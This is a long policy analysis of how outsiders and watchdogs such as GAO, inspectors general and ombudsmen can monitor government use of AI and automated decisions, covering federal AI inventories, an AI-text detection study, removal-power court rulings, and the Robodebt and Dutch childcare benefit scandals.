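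Other omissions are harder to defend. Brookings notes that the inventory does not cover AI deployed through DOGE, and HUD's list omits SweetREX. OMB lets agencies withhold entries on the same grounds as records under freedom-of-information law, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counted 24 withheld entries in the published file, 15 of them from NASA.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small companies with loans and contracts, published no AI inventory until March 2026. GAO found that from 2021 to 2023, SBA officials, who had asked about AI only within the technology office, believed they had nothing to report, although the agency was using a machine-learning model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but it missed that deadline.

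SBA officials could not tell GAO why. The people who had compiled the list had left, and nobody had documented their decisions. The agency paused all its AI in March 2025, and the inventory it finally published listed seven early-stage projects. GAO recommended written procedures for reporting, and the agency agreed.

### Does the evidence show under-reporting?

The SBA case is one of the few in which an outsider compared an agency's public reporting with the AI it was using. The agency had clearly under-reported, but GAO's account suggests carelessness more than concealment. Officials had little to gain from hiding a fraud-detection model, which most voters would probably have welcomed.

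An earlier and wider audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also found errors, with incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. Many of the errors were missing fields, such as a system's stage of development. Others inflated the count, because two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI.

Agencies have an incentive to report their AI uses fully but under-report the risks. The White House wants agencies to adopt AI, so a long inventory makes an agency look good, while a risk label brings extra work and may force the agency to stop using the system. The 2025 figures fit this pattern reasonably well, because the number of uses rose by 69% and the number with a risk label rose by only 27%. However, NASA's research projects account for about a third of the resulting fall in the share of uses with a risk label, and the change in the risk test probably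 accounts for much of the rest.

Disclosure has also improved in ways that self-interest alone would not predict. Brookings counted 21 reporting agencies in 2023 and 41 in 2025, and the number of reported uses grew fivefold. Agencies have listed systems that invite criticism, including two used at the health department to look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity. According to FedScoop, Wirtschafter credited the inventory with letting the public see such uses. But Friedler found that Veterans Affairs published more detail in 2024 than it did later about how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI.

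Agencies have reported poorly on the risks of their own AI use, and some removed labels just as those labels became burdensome. This supports the premise but does not establish a motive, because staff shortages and confusing definitions would leave many of the same gaps. A monitor would need to correct for both. In practice, the motive matters less than agencies' ability to leave the most important answers blank for months.

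Some countries directly inform the people affected. Sanders and Schneier point to a 2016 French law that requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm has automated an administrative decision about them, and lets them appeal to a person. A claimant who gets this notice knows to ask questions even if the ministry's central list is wrong.

### Looking for AI in official prose

Outsiders can also look for traces that governments leave unintentionally. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) tested whether official documents reveal the use of language models. It used 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, dated 2021 or between 2024 and 25 April 2026. The 2021 documents predate ChatGPT's public release and served as a baseline.

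Each document's score comes from Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a text into segments and classifies each as human or AI writing. The score is the fraction of the document that Pangram attributes to AI. An average score of 0.10 could mean that AI wrote a tenth of every document, or all of one document in ten.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average score, 2021 | Average score, 2026 (95% interval) |
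|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, Chinese army newspaper | 100 | 0.00 | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 0.01 | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |
| Chinese science ministry | 42 | 0.00 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |
| *Military Review*, US Army journal | 35 | 0.00 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.17) |
| News from DARPA, US military research agency | 13 | 0.00 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.20) |
| US Federal Register | 86 | 0.00 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.03) |
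| Chinese State Council documents | 19 | 0.00 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Chinese official policy commentary | 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Other Chinese ministry documents | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.01) |
| White House science office news | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |

The three highest Chinese sources and *Military Review* were the only four of the ten sources to show a statistically significant sign of AI writing in 2026. With each source weighted equally, the average was 0.07 for China (0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 for the United States (0.01 to 0.11). These intervals overlap too much to show which government uses more AI.

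In both China and the United States, the detector found much more AI writing in articles and news than in most of the formal documents. The formal documents of the State Council, China's cabinet, scored about as low as the Federal Register. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI writing appears closer to policymaking in China than in the United States. For instance, the Cyberspace Administration writes many of China's rules on AI. But their sample from that agency mixes rules with news and commentary, and one text that scored 1.00 was an essay praising a new policy.

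The Federal Register matters most here because it publishes the rules that agencies make and repeal. Atkinson and O'Bryan report no signal in it, although the average for 2026 was 0.01, with an interval that reaches zero. A single notice that scored 0.51 could account for much of that average. The notice reorganised part of the health department so that its technology office would report directly to the secretary.

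### How far to trust the detector

The study's main strength is its 2021 baseline. Language models were not in general use that year, so nearly anything the detector flagged was a false alarm, and it flagged almost nothing. This makes false alarms an unlikely explanation for the rise in the four leading sources. They are still possible, because officials who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it. Independent evidence of Pangram's accuracy in Chinese is also limited.

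Missed AI text is probably a bigger problem than human text wrongly flagged as AI. Someone can evade a detector by paraphrasing AI text, and an official who thoroughly edits an AI draft may do so unintentionally. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a person wrote the text than a high score is that AI did.

Some of the samples are also too small to support a conclusion. The sample from the White House science office has only five documents from 2026, all of which scored zero. The interval of 0.00 to 0.00 looks precise only because the method resamples the same five documents. If one in five of the office's releases contained AI text, a sample of five would include none of them about a third of the time.

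The Federal Register sample is larger but narrow. Atkinson and O'Bryan selected documents that mentioned AI or related terms, which would normally exclude a repeal of housing rules. They also cut each document off at 50,000 characters, which shortened 123 of the 386 Federal Register documents they collected across all years. An agency's replies to public comments often come late in a long rule, so the study may have missed some of the text that officials are most likely to draft with AI.

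Pangram's maker helped fund the study and stood to benefit from a result that made its product look useful. Atkinson and O'Bryan disclose this and cite independent evaluations that rank Pangram as the strongest commercial detector. The near-zero scores for half the sources also suggest that the detector was not labeling everything as AI-written. Running the same documents through a competitor's detector would be an easy way to check the results.

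Even a perfect detector would measure only who wrote the words. It would give a high score to an official's text that a model had only polished, and a score of zero to a repeal that SweetREX had chosen but lawyers had written themselves. The lack of a signal in the Federal Register is therefore consistent with either extensive delegation or none.

Atkinson and O'Bryan propose running the method every month on a fixed set of sources, with selection rules chosen in advance, and treating a rise only as a reason to look more closely. The method suits this purpose because it needs no one's permission. They also warn that a published score could prompt false accusations against particular officials or persuade rival governments that they are falling behind.

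### Records, reporters and AI companies

To observe delegation directly, outsiders need records of what the AI recommended and what officials did next. They can seek these records in several ways, and different people can obstruct each one.

| Method | What it can show | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-text detection | AI writing in published documents | Officials who edit the text or publish less |
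| Freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits | Prompts, manuals, emails and records of staff decisions | The agency, through exemptions and delay, unless a court overrules it |
| Journalism | Unlisted systems and how staff use them | Agency leaders who deter staff from talking |
| AI companies' usage data | How often officials use a model and for what tasks | The company, or the government through its contract |

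Freedom-of-information requests can produce the most relevant evidence. Democracy Forward used them to obtain SweetREX's guide for reviewers, but HUD withheld many of the prompts. Requesters also have to know that a system exists before they can ask for its records. Even inventory entries with little detail help with this, because they give requesters a name and an office. A lawsuit can force an agency to disclose more, as in the humanities grants case, but usually only after the agency has acted.

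Journalists can find systems that no inventory lists. Reporters brought SweetREX to public attention, and ProPublica obtained the code of the tool that flagged veterans' contracts. FedScoop also obtained internal guidance showing that OMB's original deadlines for the 2025 inventories had already passed, partly because of a government shutdown. But reporters depend on people willing to talk, who are more likely to describe a failure than a system that works. Press reports can therefore establish that something happened in one office, but they rarely show how common it is.

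AI companies may hold the broadest data. *Who's in Charge?* worked from conversations, and a company could in principle do the same to count how often government users ask a model for a recommendation and how often they ask only for a draft. It could publish the percentages without revealing any conversation. It would still not know whether an official followed the advice, and it may see nothing if the model runs on the government's own servers.

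The government also has a good deal of control over what these companies reveal. OMB's M-25-21 advises agencies to seek contract terms that protect federal information from unauthorised disclosure or use. Companies also have commercial reasons for caution. Government Executive reported that the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let the military use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute was not about usage data, but it could deter suppliers from publishing unwelcome figures about their government customers.

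None of these methods routinely shows how often officials reverse an AI's recommendation, though agencies could often calculate it from records they already keep. HUD, for example, would only need to count the yellow cells in which staff disagreed.

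## What makes a monitor independent, tested on United States watchdogs

HUD's inspector general had the legal right to ask for those spreadsheets and count the cells. Inspectors general work inside federal agencies, audit and investigate them, and can demand their records. But President Trump dismissed HUD's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, before DOGE brought SweetREX to the department.

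### Seven things to check

A watchdog can be independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to check each one separately. The table covers the two American watchdogs best placed to examine the government's use of AI. It describes their legal position, which has not always matched what happened in practice.

| What to check | Inspector general of a large department | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders suggest names |
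| Who can dismiss the head | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for listed causes |
| Who controls the money | Congress sets the budget, and OMB releases it | Congress |
| What it may see | The agency's records, with few exceptions | Most agencies' records, and it can sue for them |
| Whether it can publish unasked | Yes, though some secretaries can block sensitive audits | Yes |
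| Whether it can force change | No, it makes recommendations and refers crimes to prosecutors | Rarely |
| What skills it has | Auditors and investigators who know one agency | Auditors who work across government, and technology specialists |

The first five rows are the tests of independence. Enforcement powers and skills affect how useful the monitor is. An auditor whom nobody can dismiss but who cannot interpret a system's logs will learn little about delegation.

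Control over dismissal probably matters most, because it affects how the monitor uses its other powers. An inspector general who expects to be fired over an unwelcome report may never ask for the records needed to write it.

### Inspectors general since January 2025

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978. There are now more than 70 inspectors general, and the president appoints about half of them. In fiscal year 2024 they issued 2,042 reports, and their investigations led to 3,675 criminal prosecutions, according to Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*.

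By one count, Trump dismissed 15 of the 25 Senate-confirmed inspectors general in office in his first week, and the total reached 17 by October. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* (2026) counts 17 in January alone. New presidents had usually left inspectors general in place. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the presidential appointees in 1981 but reappointed five of them after both parties objected.

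Trump gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the case-specific reasons that the law required. Several of the dismissed officials sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, which she called "obvious" (The Washington Times, 2025). But she refused to reinstate them, because Trump could then have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as saying that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm". She did not decide whether the Constitution allows Congress to impose even these conditions.

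The protection was therefore weak even before Trump ignored it. It entitled Congress to a warning and an explanation, which might have given senators time to object, but it did not let an inspector general stay in office against the president's wishes.

Dorgelo and colleagues see compelling evidence that Trump wanted to retaliate or prevent unwelcome investigations. Trump dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development shortly after that office reported that the administration's cuts had left oversight of humanitarian aid largely non-operational. He kept the Homeland Security inspector general, whom a panel of other inspectors general had found in 2024 to have abused his authority. These two cases suggest such a motive, but they cannot explain the whole January sweep. Dorgelo worked at OMB under President Biden, and the think tank that published the analysis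 leans left.

The administration also used its control over funding. Inspectors general share a council that trains their staff, investigates complaints against them and hosts many of their websites. OMB withheld the council's funding from the start of October 2025, although the money was already in the council's account. More than two dozen inspectors' websites went down, including some with whistleblower hotlines. An OMB spokesperson called inspectors general corrupt and partisan, while two senior Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins, objected to the cut. OMB later released what CREW describes as only a fraction of the money. An inspector general who wanted to examine OMB's AI policy would have to consider that OMB controls the council's funding.

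Inspectors general also had less access to information and fewer skilled staff. The Department of Education reportedly refused to give its inspector general information about its staff cuts. The inspector general's office at the Social Security Administration lost about 14% of its staff in six months. Some trained auditors and investigators left the office, and others moved to field offices to take benefit claims.

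Dorgelo and colleagues found that few inspectors general published investigations of alleged misconduct by the administration in its first nine months. A whistleblower told Senate Democrats that the acting inspector general at Social Security had an informal policy of not contradicting or criticising DOGE. This is a single allegation. Thorough audits also often take a year or more, so some investigations may simply not have been finished. Comparing the offices that lost their inspectors general with those that kept them would be more informative.

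### The replacements

At the end of 2025, 55% of the 38 presidentially appointed inspector general posts were vacant, according to CREW. Most of the newly confirmed inspectors general had worked for the Trump administration. Cheryl Mason, for example, had been a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before she became the department's inspector general. Mark Lee Greenblatt, whom Trump dismissed from the Interior Department, said that such a move from the administration to independent overseer "strains credulity".

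*Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (Broadwater, 2026) reported that by August 2026 some of the new appointees were investigating alleged fraud in the states instead of the agencies they were supposed to scrutinise. One of them, a former Republican congressman, had publicly praised Trump and attacked the Democratic governor of California. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) described cancelled reports, deleted web pages and mass firings. At Veterans Affairs, some employees alleged that Mason was "watering down" oversight, according to *Trump’s IG pick at the VA is ‘watering down’ oversight* (Newhouse, 2026).

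Veterans Affairs matters most here because it has nearly half of the government's listed high-impact AI uses. It also provides the best evidence that these offices can still be useful. In January 2026, six months after Mason's confirmation, her office warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of the AI chat tools its clinicians were using. The office published this preliminary finding before completing its full review because patients might be at risk.

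The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration also published awkward figures in 2025, showing that the IRS had lost almost a third of the revenue agents who conduct audits by March. Neither this report nor the warning about chat tools measured how far officials relied on AI to make decisions. But an office that can ask clinicians how they use a chatbot could also find out how often claims examiners overrule one.

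So a watchdog with a doubtful appointment can still publish some critical reports. The chat-tool warning concerned a missing procedure, which a secretary can promise to fix. A finding that officials no longer decided veterans' claims would be much more embarrassing, and nobody knows whether the same office would publish it.

Inspectors general can be incompetent or corrupt, as the Homeland Security case suggests, and someone has to be able to remove them. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GAO found flaws in the system for overseeing them. Requiring the president to show good cause for a removal would allow incompetent or corrupt inspectors general to be removed while protecting the others. The Supreme Court has since made it doubtful that Congress can impose this requirement.

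### Why the president may dismiss agency heads

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, has five seats. Congress gave its commissioners seven-year terms and let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress copied it for dozens of other agencies. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats without alleging any of the three causes, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

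On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts began from the Constitution's statement that the executive power belongs to a president. No president can do all the work, he reasoned, so officials do some of it using the president's power. If the president cannot dismiss them, he argued, voters cannot fairly hold the president responsible for what they do. James Madison called this line of accountability a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officials to the president and from the president to the community.

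Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are independent of politics. He argued that officials often become more dependent on Congress when it shields them from the president.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution contains nothing about removing such officials. Elected politicians had decided to keep some work at a distance from party politics, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted that. She argued that an agency's other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A rule that both parties must have seats means little if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party, and the FTC now has only two commissioners. She also quoted the 1935 Court's warning that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

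Roberts's argument is strong for an agency that fines companies or writes rules for them, because people who lose money under a rule should be able to vote against someone responsible for it. The argument applies less well to a body that only measures what the government does, because voters need its findings to decide whom to blame. Roberts himself quotes Alexander Hamilton on the public's need for an opportunity of "discovering with facility and clearness the misconduct of the persons they trust". If an AI system in effect decides benefit claims and the department doesn't report it, voters will find it hard to hold the president responsible for the change.

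An unelected monitor can still do political damage, for instance by publishing a misleading figure just before an election, and voters cannot remove it. But if the president can dismiss the monitor at will, the president gains the same influence over what voters learn. A fixed term, published methods and removal for proven misconduct would protect better against a biased monitor, if the Constitution allows them.

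### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that the president still needs cause to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The Court said that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before being dismissed, and that judges could keep her in office while she challenged the dismissal. It did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify removing her.

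The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. Roberts based the exception on two early national banks, which also influenced monetary policy without being fully under the president's control. The Research Service suggests that other officials may now have to find similar precedents from the country's first decades.

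A monitor inside the executive branch would struggle to find a precedent for its independence. The closest is the Comptroller of the Treasury, an office Congress created in 1789 to check the government's accounts. Sotomayor cites Madison's comment that there might be strong reasons not to let the president dismiss such an officer at will. Roberts replies that Madison actually proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President", and on that reading the office is a precedent against an independent auditor.

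### Is measuring an executive power?

*Slaughter* does not settle whether the president must be able to dismiss someone who only measures and reports. The Court wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". The FTC did so by writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. A monitor that counted how often HUD's staff rejected SweetREX's recommendations would do none of these things.

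Five of the six justices in the majority, all but Clarence Thomas, also joined a passage that left room for such a body. The passage contrasts the power to bring lawsuits with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", a phrase from a 1976 case. Those powers may merely help Congress to legislate. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, speculated in December 2025, before *Slaughter*, that protection might survive only for agencies with "purely advisory functions", such as the Commission on Civil Rights.

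However, a limited role may not be enough to keep a monitor independent. Sotomayor's list of agencies that the president would probably now control includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents and recommends improvements but cannot fine anyone. Her list is a prediction by a judge on the losing side. A future government could also argue that examining how agencies apply the law is part of supervising them, and therefore part of the president's job.

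The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which analyses the government's counterterrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress, has come closest to testing what makes a monitor independent. Trump dismissed two of its members in 2025, and a district judge ruled the dismissals unlawful. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reported the judge's warning that such a power of dismissal would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee".

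In July the appeals court suspended that ruling, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The board's statute did not explicitly protect its members from dismissal, and the judges would infer such protection only for bodies that decide cases. The board's members had less protection because they only analysed and advised. The dismissals left the board without enough members to do its official work, but this did not change the outcome.

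The order was provisional and depended on what Congress had left out of the statute. Congress would therefore have to spell out protection for an AI monitor and limit it to reading records and publishing findings. Courts might uphold such a law, but that is uncertain after *Slaughter*. Congress could largely avoid the question by putting the monitor in the legislative branch, where it already has an auditor.

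### The auditor that belongs to Congress

Congress created GAO in 1921 and made it independent of the executive departments. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single fifteen-year term. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, the president nominates one, and the Senate votes on the nominee. The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, but Congress can, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. The resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress has never used either method.

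This arrangement limits what GAO can do. In 1985 Congress passed a law to shrink the federal deficit through automatic spending cuts. OMB and the Congressional Budget Office would estimate the deficit and the necessary cuts, the Comptroller General would review their figures and set the final amounts, and the president would have to order those cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role by seven votes to two. Five justices reasoned that deciding which cuts the law required meant executing it, and that Congress cannot give that task to an officer it can remove.

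Justice Byron White thought this gave too much weight to a removal power that Congress had never used. He pointed out that Congress could not pass a joint resolution without either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It is hard to see the Comptroller General of 1986 as controlled by Congress. But White was in dissent, and *Slaughter* cites *Bowsher* with approval.

GAO can still start work without a request, as it did for its September 2025 review of the government's AI rules. It found 94 current requirements that applied across the government or had government-wide effects, from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB guidance documents. It also identified ten oversight and advisory groups with a role in federal AI, all in the executive branch. GAO noted that congressional committees also oversee AI, but within their own subject areas. These findings support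 the premise that monitoring falls to the executive by default.

Many of these rules are easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI contained more than 100 requirements for agencies, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. An AI monitor created by executive order would be just as vulnerable.

### GAO under pressure

OMB and the White House science office declined to meet GAO for the review, although the science office sent written comments. Dorgelo and colleagues report that OMB had publicly told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate at all" with GAO, and its director called GAO "something that shouldn't exist". The dispute was mainly about spending. GAO had found several times that the administration was unlawfully withholding money Congress had approved.

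GAO can sue for records, but suing is slow and uncertain. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for information about his energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether GAO should get the documents. In 2017 Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue, but a lawsuit over an AI system's logs could still take longer than the system stays in use.

In May 2025 DOGE asked to send a team to GAO, as it had done at many agencies. GAO refused, saying it is part of the legislative branch. An inspector general would have found it harder to refuse.

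Congress sets GAO's budget, which brings a different risk. In the mid-1990s, a new Republican majority cut that budget by about a quarter. In 2025 a House committee approved a bill that would have cut it almost in half, but Congress eventually kept it at about $812 million. GAO is therefore much more independent of the president than of the legislators who fund it. This could become a problem if the president and the majority in Congress belong to the same party, or if Congress starts using AI heavily in its own work.

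The appointment of the GAO's leader is another weak point. Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a senior GAO official, became acting head. Trump could then nominate a successor for a term of up to fifteen years. The congressional commission's list of candidates is only an informal limit, because the law does not require the president to choose from it. A long term protects a loyalist as much as an independent auditor, so the Senate's confirmation vote matters a great deal.

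It is also unclear how far working in the legislative branch protects an official from dismissal. Trump tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who works in the Library of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has let her stay in office while she challenges the dismissal, but it has not ruled on the merits. Her office regulates copyright, which makes it easier to describe her as an executive officer. A president would have a harder time making that argument about GAO's audit work. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn writes that *Slaughter* may spare legislative agencies, although the opinion refers more generally to functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch.

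### Independent of the president, or able to enforce?

Together, *Slaughter* and *Bowsher* suggest that an American monitor can be independent of the president or enforce its findings, but hardly both. The president could probably dismiss the head of an executive-branch monitor that had the power to order HUD to switch off SweetREX. If GAO issued that order, it would be executing the law on behalf of Congress.

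Giving an executive-branch monitor both power and protection from dismissal could even end its independence. The majority in *Slaughter* noted that when protection from dismissal is unlawful, the Court has usually removed the protection and left the agency's powers intact. A monitor with the power to license AI systems could then become a licensing office under the president's control. In *Bowsher*, by contrast, the Court struck down the Comptroller General's new power and left his tenure unchanged.

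Courts are an exception, since federal judges have life tenure and can order an agency to stop. But they have to wait for someone to sue and do not run continuous audits. The Federal Reserve is another exception, but its independence depends on a history that no AI monitor has.

GAO has a little more leverage than the general rule suggests. It can sue to release money that the president has unlawfully withheld, although it had done so only once before 2025. Lawyers dispute whether this power is constitutional. GAO also hears complaints from companies that lose bids for federal contracts. The agency must normally pause the contract while GAO considers a timely complaint, unless the agency finds an urgent reason to go ahead. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always accept it. A federal appeals court upheld this system in 1986.

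Agencies have been much slower to act on GAO's advice about AI. In 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements. By July 2025, the agencies had carried out four. Some of the others probably became less urgent when Trump replaced Biden's policies, so the count is an imperfect measure of GAO's influence.

Congress could separate measuring from enforcing. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could require every agency to record how often officials overrule each high-impact AI system and to submit the figures to GAO. It could also ban spending on a system if the agency did not record and submit its figures. GAO would report which figures were missing, and the ban would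 take effect under the statute without GAO having to order it.

This would probably be safer than the arrangement in *Bowsher*, because it is easier to establish that a report is missing than to determine the right size of a spending cut. It would have less effect on an agency that submitted complete figures showing that officials almost never disagreed with the AI. Congress would then have to decide how to respond, and any new law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

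## How auditors, ombudsmen, courts and data protection authorities have fared elsewhere

Many democracies protect their watchdogs from dismissal better than the United States does. Australia and the Netherlands both had an ombudsman, a public auditor, a data protection authority and administrative courts when their governments automated the search for benefit fraud and overpayments. Officials in both countries then spent years demanding money from people who did not owe it. Inquiries have since reconstructed who knew what and when, so these cases provide unusually clear evidence of whether independent bodies catch harmful automation and how late they do so.

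### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australian law reduces people's benefits according to the wages they earn in each fortnight. Recipients report these earnings to the benefits agency, then the Department of Human Services, while the tax office holds annual figures from employers. The department had compared the two sets of records for years. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, reports roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff could investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, and could require employers to supply records.

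In mid-2015 the department began a process that became known as Robodebt. The department spread a person's annual pay evenly over the year's fortnights and asked the person to explain any fortnight in which this average exceeded the earnings they had reported. If they could not, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose a student claims benefits for the first half of the year while earning nothing, then earns A$13,000 from a job in the second half. She reports all of this correctly. Averaging spreads her income into A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had no job. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150, the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$175 a fortnight and bills her for A$2,275, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits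 do not.

Robodebt used arithmetic rather than AI, but it delegated a great deal. The department stopped asking employers for records and left recipients to find payslips that could be six years old. If they did not respond, the system filled the gaps with averages. This let the department plan about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. As with SweetREX's spreadsheet, people who disagreed had to do the work, but here they were often poor and had no lawyer.

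### What officials told the Ombudsman

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had known about the legal problem before the scheme began. In December 2014 its own lawyers advised that the law did not support averaging. The Royal Commission into Robodebt later found that the proposal put to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor this advice.

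Complaints surged in late 2016, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs how the two departments handled the inquiry.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. The department had the 2014 advice and a short new one from January 2017, which accepted averaging as a "last resort". Its lawyers said the request covered both, but the department sent only the new one. The Ombudsman's staff had already seen a 2015 briefing to ministers that mentioned a need for legislation, so they asked again. On 1 March they received both, with a note claiming that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to deal with the earlier concerns.

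In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution, because her most important admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court. The officials who drafted the note, however, had not been involved in 2015. Less than two years after the decision, they were piecing together their department's reasons from old emails, and a colleague who had been involved told them he could not remember how the proposal got through.

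Human Services saw the Ombudsman's tight deadline as an opportunity. One official wrote that the department could "effectively co-write the report", because busy investigators would copy and paste its suggested wording. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.

The Ombudsman's report, published in April 2017, concluded that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". This is close to circular. If the department has only an annual total, it can do no better than an average, but the average may still be wrong. Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, declined to comment on the policy behind the scheme. His recommendations dealt mainly with clearer letters, help for vulnerable people and a recovery fee. According to The Canberra Times, he also left out a draft passage on whether the scheme was legal. The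 Royal Commission concluded that his investigation "did more harm than good", because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism.

Officials' dishonesty explains only part of this failure. The Ombudsman's staff had the 2014 advice more than five weeks before the report came out. They could have formally demanded the remaining documents or reported that the legal question was unresolved. The office had the independence it needed, but it asked whether the system was working as designed and gave too little attention to whether the design was lawful. The department was still averaging incomes in April 2019, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the recommendations.

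### Early rulings that stopped nothing

Other independent decision-makers saw the problem almost at once. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not establish that a debt existed or how large it was, and at most gave the department a reason to investigate. By mid-April, officials were compiling a list of ten Robodebt decisions that the tribunal had overturned.

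These rulings bound the department only in the individual cases, and the tribunal did not publish them. A government lawyer recommended accepting Carney's decision without appeal, so no higher court considered it. An appeals official had worried that leaving a similar ruling uncontested would "open up Pandora's box", but the department cancelled or recalculated individual debts and kept sending out others.

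Robodebt ended because public legal aid lawyers challenged it in the Federal Court. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded in a letter to the court on 25 November 2019 that it had acted unlawfully when it raised a debt against Deanna Amato by averaging her income. This was more than four years after the scheme began and almost five after the first legal advice. Most of the people it targeted were reviewed after the public alarm. The Australian Government later acknowledged that about 681,000 reviews dated from early 2017 onwards.

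The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. According to AAP, it was meant to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Some claimants will not be paid until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

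The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-level decisions on benefits. It also called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for their technical quality and their effects on fairness, bias and ease of use. These criteria are sensible for preventing another Robodebt, but they omit whether officials still understand or control what the system decides.

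The government accepted, at least in principle, 56 of the 57 recommendations listed on the commission's website. It rejected the one that would have repealed the exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests. Journalists and legal aid lawyers would need that change to see Cabinet documents, but a monitor with its own right to see them would not.

Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission was slow. In April 2024 it decided not to pursue the officials whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. After complaints, its own inspector found that its head had mismanaged a conflict of interest involving one of those officials. An outside lawyer reconsidered the decision, and the finding about the misleading of the Ombudsman came nine years after the event.

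### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for closer checks, and one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then reclaimed the entire allowance over small errors, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Many families received demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

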